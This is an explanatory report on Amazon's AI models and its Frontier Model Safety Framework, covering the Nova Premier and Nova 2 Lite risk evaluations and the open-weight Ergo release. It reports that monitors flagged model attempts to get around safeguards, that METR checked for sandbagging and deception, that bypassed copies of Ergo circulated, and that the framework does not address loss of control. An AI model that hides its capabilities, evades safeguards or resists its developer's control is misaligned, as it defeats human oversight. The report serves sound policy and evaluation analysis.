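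Measured against his hope in June, Ergo is real progress in under six months. It makes Amazon a contender among leading open-weight models, but not one of the leaders overall. In June he said the weakness was in "the very largest, most demanding workloads", and Amazon still trails most on long, difficult tasks. He has set himself until mid-2027. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fortune that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone" (Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*).

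### Building models while funding Anthropic

Amazon can make money from AI without having the best model, because Bedrock sells models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others, and AWS earns revenue whichever one a customer picks. Amazon also owns a stake in Anthropic, one of the leading developers. That investment was $8 billion in December 2025, according to Dataconomy, and Stan put it at $33 billion in June 2026. In July, The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* reported that Amazon's investments in Anthropic and OpenAI together could exceed $100 billion.

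Anthropic is also a large customer. AWS is its primary training partner and has signed computing deals with OpenAI worth up to $100 billion, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI data centers. Its own models can look like a small part of its AI business by comparison.

Amazon's models still serve a purpose. Amazon can give Ergo away and earn money when customers run it on AWS, which a company that only makes models cannot easily do. Ergo also gives customers a reason to try Amazon's Trainium chips, and the team building it gives the chip designers demanding users inside the company. Amazon did part of Ergo's post-training on Trainium, alongside other chips.

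Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and DeSantis also said customers had asked for a competitive American one because of concerns about security, regulation and continuity of supply. Demand for open-weight models in general is growing quickly. Their share of traffic through one service at the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November.

Closed American models also carry supply risks. In June 2026, following a government order, Anthropic suspended customers' access to its newest models three days after releasing them. Jassy had raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the government acted, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* (2026). An in-house model offers some protection against such interruptions, though on the hardest tasks Ergo would be a poor substitute for the models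 it replaced.

The main posts, as of early December 2026, are as follows.

| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the AGI organization | Rohit Prasad | Mid-2023 to end of 2025 |
| Head of AI models, custom chips and quantum computing | Peter DeSantis | Since December 2025 |
| Head of Frontier Model Research | Pieter Abbeel | Since December 2025 |
| Head of the AGI Lab in San Francisco | David Luan | December 2024 to February 2026; lab closed July 2026 |

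## Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and its use, 2025 to 2026

The Frontier Model Safety Framework is Amazon's policy on testing its own AI models for severe public-safety risks before release. Amazon published it in February 2025, when Rohit Prasad still ran the AGI organization, and it gives the organization's leader a formal role.

The policy grew out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Amazon and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to decide what level of risk from their models would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below it, and publish their plans by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Amazon feedback on the framework during its development.

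### Thresholds and decisions

The framework covers frontier models that Amazon develops, so it does not apply to Claude or the other outside models on Bedrock. It gives no test, such as an amount of computing power, for when a model counts as frontier. For each of three dangers it sets a critical capability threshold, the level of ability at which Amazon may not deploy a model publicly without suitable safeguards:

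- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:** the model can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.
- **Offensive cyber operations:** the model would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of the field, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and to automate the development and use of attacks on them.
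- **Automated AI research and development:** the model can take the place of human researchers and fully automate the work of researching, building and deploying frontier models that pose severe risks, for example by speeding up work on CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

For the first two, the model must also provide "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Uplift is the difference a model makes to how well people carry out a harmful task. Researchers can measure it in a controlled trial by giving the model to one group and not to another.

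These thresholds are high enough that a model would not meet the first if it helped only trained chemists, or the third if it did only half the work of an AI research team.

Amazon says it tests models during training, before deployment, and before any major update that could make a released model much more capable. It starts with a "maximal capability evaluation", which looks for the most a model can do. Amazon uses automated benchmarks, red teaming (in which experts try to draw out harmful behavior) and uplift studies.

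If a model reaches a threshold, Amazon must add safeguards. Safety measures, such as training the model to refuse and filtering prompts and answers, make it hard to get dangerous help from the model. Security measures stop outsiders from stealing the model's weights (its trained parameters) or disabling its protections. Amazon then runs a "safeguards evaluation" to check that these measures work, and must not deploy the model until they do.

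If a model exceeds a threshold, the testing team must notify the senior vice president for the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's "senior leadership" approves the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. No outside body can block a release, and the senior vice president who is notified is also responsible for the model's success.

The framework identifies people by post rather than by name, so the change from Prasad to Peter DeSantis changed who received the reports but not the procedure. The framework does not give Pieter Abbeel's post a separate role.

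Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. Its January 2026 evaluation of Nova 2 Lite still cited the 2025 version. That version lists the San Francisco lab, which has since closed, among Amazon's investments in safety research.

### The Nova Premier evaluation, July 2025

Nova Premier, the flagship model Amazon released in April 2025, was the first evaluated under the framework. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues on Amazon's own responsible AI team published the full results in July, more than two months after the release, in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025).

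Premier scored higher than the older Nova Pro on all four automated tests of biology and chemistry. The gains were small on hazardous knowledge but larger on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where accuracy rose from 34% to 48%. These tests serve as an early warning, since a model can know a lot about a field without being able to guide a beginner through real laboratory work.

An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, then gave Premier 120 questions on biology chosen as possible signs of uplift. Three specialists graded each answer. Premier answered 78 of the questions directly, including 44 that the experts had said it should definitely refuse. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

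That conclusion supports the release only weakly. The model's refusals often failed, and the study did not measure uplift as the framework defines it, because it did not compare people with and without the model. Krishna and colleagues called the analysis limited and exploratory, and promised more rigorous studies for later models.

Amazon tested Premier's ability to carry out cyber operations with 40 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. Premier showed more security knowledge than Nova Pro but solved no more of the challenges. Amazon's security staff also tried to get Premier to help write malware and find unknown flaws in software. They reported that its refusals and filters withstood these attempts, and judged that it met the framework's requirements.

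The filters make these results harder to interpret. In one challenge, they stopped Premier before it could write a working attack, and the paper attributes other unfinished attempts to the model's caution rather than a lack of knowledge. A maximal capability evaluation is meant to measure what a model could do if someone got around its protections, but a low score with the filters on mostly shows that the filters work.

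Amazon tested Premier's AI research ability with RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. Premier could plan its work and fix some errors but struggled to finish. METR reviewed six tasks and found that every solution either did not work or fell well short of the reference solution. Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed on a research goal. Other AI models checked the results for behavior such as unsafe tool use or attempts to get around safeguards, and flagged 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro. Amazon reviewed the flagged cases and decided that none crossed a threshold.

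METR saw no signs of sabotage or strategic deception in the logs it examined. Because the filters had been on, it recommended repeating some tests without them to rule out "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do. It agreed that Premier had not crossed the AI research threshold. This is the best supported of the three findings, since a model that cannot finish single engineering tasks is far from able to replace a research team.

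Amazon concluded that Premier was safe for public release.

### The Nova 2 Lite evaluation, January 2026

Amazon's next report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), covered Nova 2 Lite, a small reasoning model the company had released in December 2025. The report compared Lite with the two earlier models. The table gives the main automated scores as percentages. Lite's biology and chemistry scores are its best across its reasoning settings.

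| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| Finding errors in lab procedures (multiple choice) | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Finding errors in lab procedures (written answers) | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Cyber challenges, without guidance | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
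| Cyber challenges, with guidance | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Lite scored about as well as the much more expensive Premier in biology. Both scored higher on the virology test than expert virologists, who average 22.1% even with internet access. But the test covers only troubleshooting, one part of what the CBRN threshold describes.

Lite's human study was far more substantial than Premier's. Nemesys tested uplift with nearly 800 participants and judged Lite below the CBRN threshold overall. But it also found a "meaningful" uplift in the radiological domain, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring of related topics.

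Amazon did more than the framework strictly required, since the model was under the threshold. But Krishna and colleagues do not give the size of the uplift or say how much would have counted as "material". The framework does not set a number either, so the evaluators have to decide how close to the threshold a model may come.

Lite solved four of the 40 cyber challenges without guidance, compared with one each for the earlier models. Most of the improvement came on easy challenges. Amazon also tested it on Hack The Box, a platform with realistic practice networks. Lite worked first alone, then with extra information where it had failed, and finally as an assistant to a person. The testers saw only a marginal improvement in cloud security, within 10% of the human baseline. They concluded that Lite would not enable a moderately skilled attacker to find and exploit new, high-value flaws.

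METR again found that the model did not cross the AI research threshold, based mainly on RE-Bench transcripts and benchmark scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out that poor testing had badly understated the model's abilities. METR's statement is a useful outside opinion but not an independent test, and it covers only one of the three domains. No outside organization reviewed the cyber results for either model.

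Amazon judged Lite safe for release and noted that the findings also apply broadly to Nova Act, its browser agent, which runs on a custom version of Lite. It said it would publish reports on other Nova models as they became generally available. Amazon was still offering Nova 2 Pro, a stronger model, only as a preview, so its report would have to wait. The framework does not specify whether a preview for selected customers counts as public deployment.

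### Ergo and its open weights

In September 2026 Amazon called for AI testing and safeguards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Less than three months later, Amazon released Ergo, its open-weight model for coding and long agent tasks.

Searches in the first days after the release turned up no separate evaluation of Ergo like the two for Nova. Amazon may well have done one, since the framework requires testing before release and both Nova reports came out about two months after their models. But the framework also commits Amazon to publishing safety information in connection with a launch. The timing matters more for an open-weight model like Ergo, because Amazon cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. With a model that runs only on its own servers, Amazon can change the filters or withdraw the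 model if a report reveals a problem.

Open weights also weaken most of the safeguards the framework describes. Filters on prompts and answers run alongside a model, so anyone hosting their own copy can leave them out. Amazon cannot monitor how people use such a copy, or fix it after someone finds a way around its refusals. The security measures are meant to keep the weights away from people who might strip out the protections, but anyone can get Ergo's weights. The safeguards built in during training do remain in each copy. Amazon removes dangerous material from the training data, trains the model to behave safely and tries to make it resist harmful fine-tuning, but someone with time and computing power might still overcome these protections.

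Amazon dealt with the radiological finding on Nova 2 Lite through filters and monitoring, neither of which would have protected a downloaded model. The important test for an open-weight release is therefore the maximal capability evaluation, ideally run with refusals removed as well as filters.

Amazon uses Ergo's license to try to control by contract uses of the model that it can no longer control technically. Companies may use, modify, redistribute and sell the model. A company that hosts it for others needs a separate agreement with Amazon once its total revenue, including that of affiliates, reaches $20 million in twelve months. The license prohibits fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. It requires human oversight, testing and notice to users when Ergo is used to help make important decisions in areas such as credit, medicine, hiring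 or law.

The day after the release, KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reported that versions with the safeguards bypassed were already circulating on Hugging Face, the site where Amazon posted the model. Using one breaches the license, but that is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

The model's size is a more practical obstacle. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight data-center graphics cards, depending on the type of card. Most people can't run it at home, but they can rent access. MapleHill Labs' *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers, including Amazon, two days after the release.

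Releasing Ergo arguably added little risk, because its open-weight rival Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available and scored higher on several tests. On FrontierML, a public machine-learning test whose results Amazon published with the model, Ergo scored 24.5, against 29.6 for Kimi and 57.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. That score gives little reason to think Ergo could soon replace human researchers. The cyber threshold is a more natural concern for a coding model, and these general scores do not show whether Ergo crosses it.

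The argument also exposes a weakness in the framework. Its CBRN and cyber thresholds measure uplift relative to what is already public, without specifying whether this includes other companies' models. If those models count, each open release raises the baseline for the next one, and a model could become quite dangerous in absolute terms without providing "material uplift" over its predecessors. If they don't count, Amazon could withhold a model that gives attackers nothing new. Amazon would do well to clarify this in the next version.

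### Internal use, loss of control and state law

Amazon's framework resembles those of other developers in its basic design. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists capability thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for halting deployment among the features such policies tend to share. It also lists conditions for halting development, which Amazon's framework lacks. Amazon promises only not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds, whereas the signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed that in extreme cases they would not "develop or deploy" such a model.

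The difference matters most for use inside the company. Under the framework, Amazon could train a model that crossed the AI research threshold, keep it from the public and use it to build the next model. Testing during training should reveal that the model had crossed the threshold, and senior executives would receive a report, but the framework restricts only public deployment. METR has evidently considered this gap, because it obtained information from Amazon showing that the company had used Nova 2 Lite internally for no more than a certain time before release.

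The thresholds also omit loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and resists correction, because the framework is mainly about people misusing a model. In a report to the OECD, Amazon said that it uses this framework to define and classify the risks of its Nova models, so the omission affects more than one document. By contrast, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework addresses models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. Amazon's testing has been somewhat broader than its framework, since METR looked for signs of sabotage and deception in Premier, but the framework does not say what Amazon would do if such signs appeared.

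The AI research threshold is unusually demanding as well. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its "High" level for self-improvement at a model that helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Amazon's threshold is met only when a model can replace the researchers altogether, so a model could greatly speed up Amazon's research without triggering any new safeguards.

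State law may require Amazon to close some of these gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Finally, they must assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. Amazon's framework leaves out both internal use and loss of control.

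New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets similar requirements for large developers and generally gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

Amazon easily passes the revenue test, but the computing test is less clear. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, and Ergo has 55 billion active parameters. Ergo would need about 300 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, several times the tens of trillions that developers have typically reported. Later training adds to the total, but Ergo may well fall below the threshold. The laws would still apply to Amazon if it has trained, or started training, a larger model. Amazon's two evaluation reports don't include computing figures that would settle the question.
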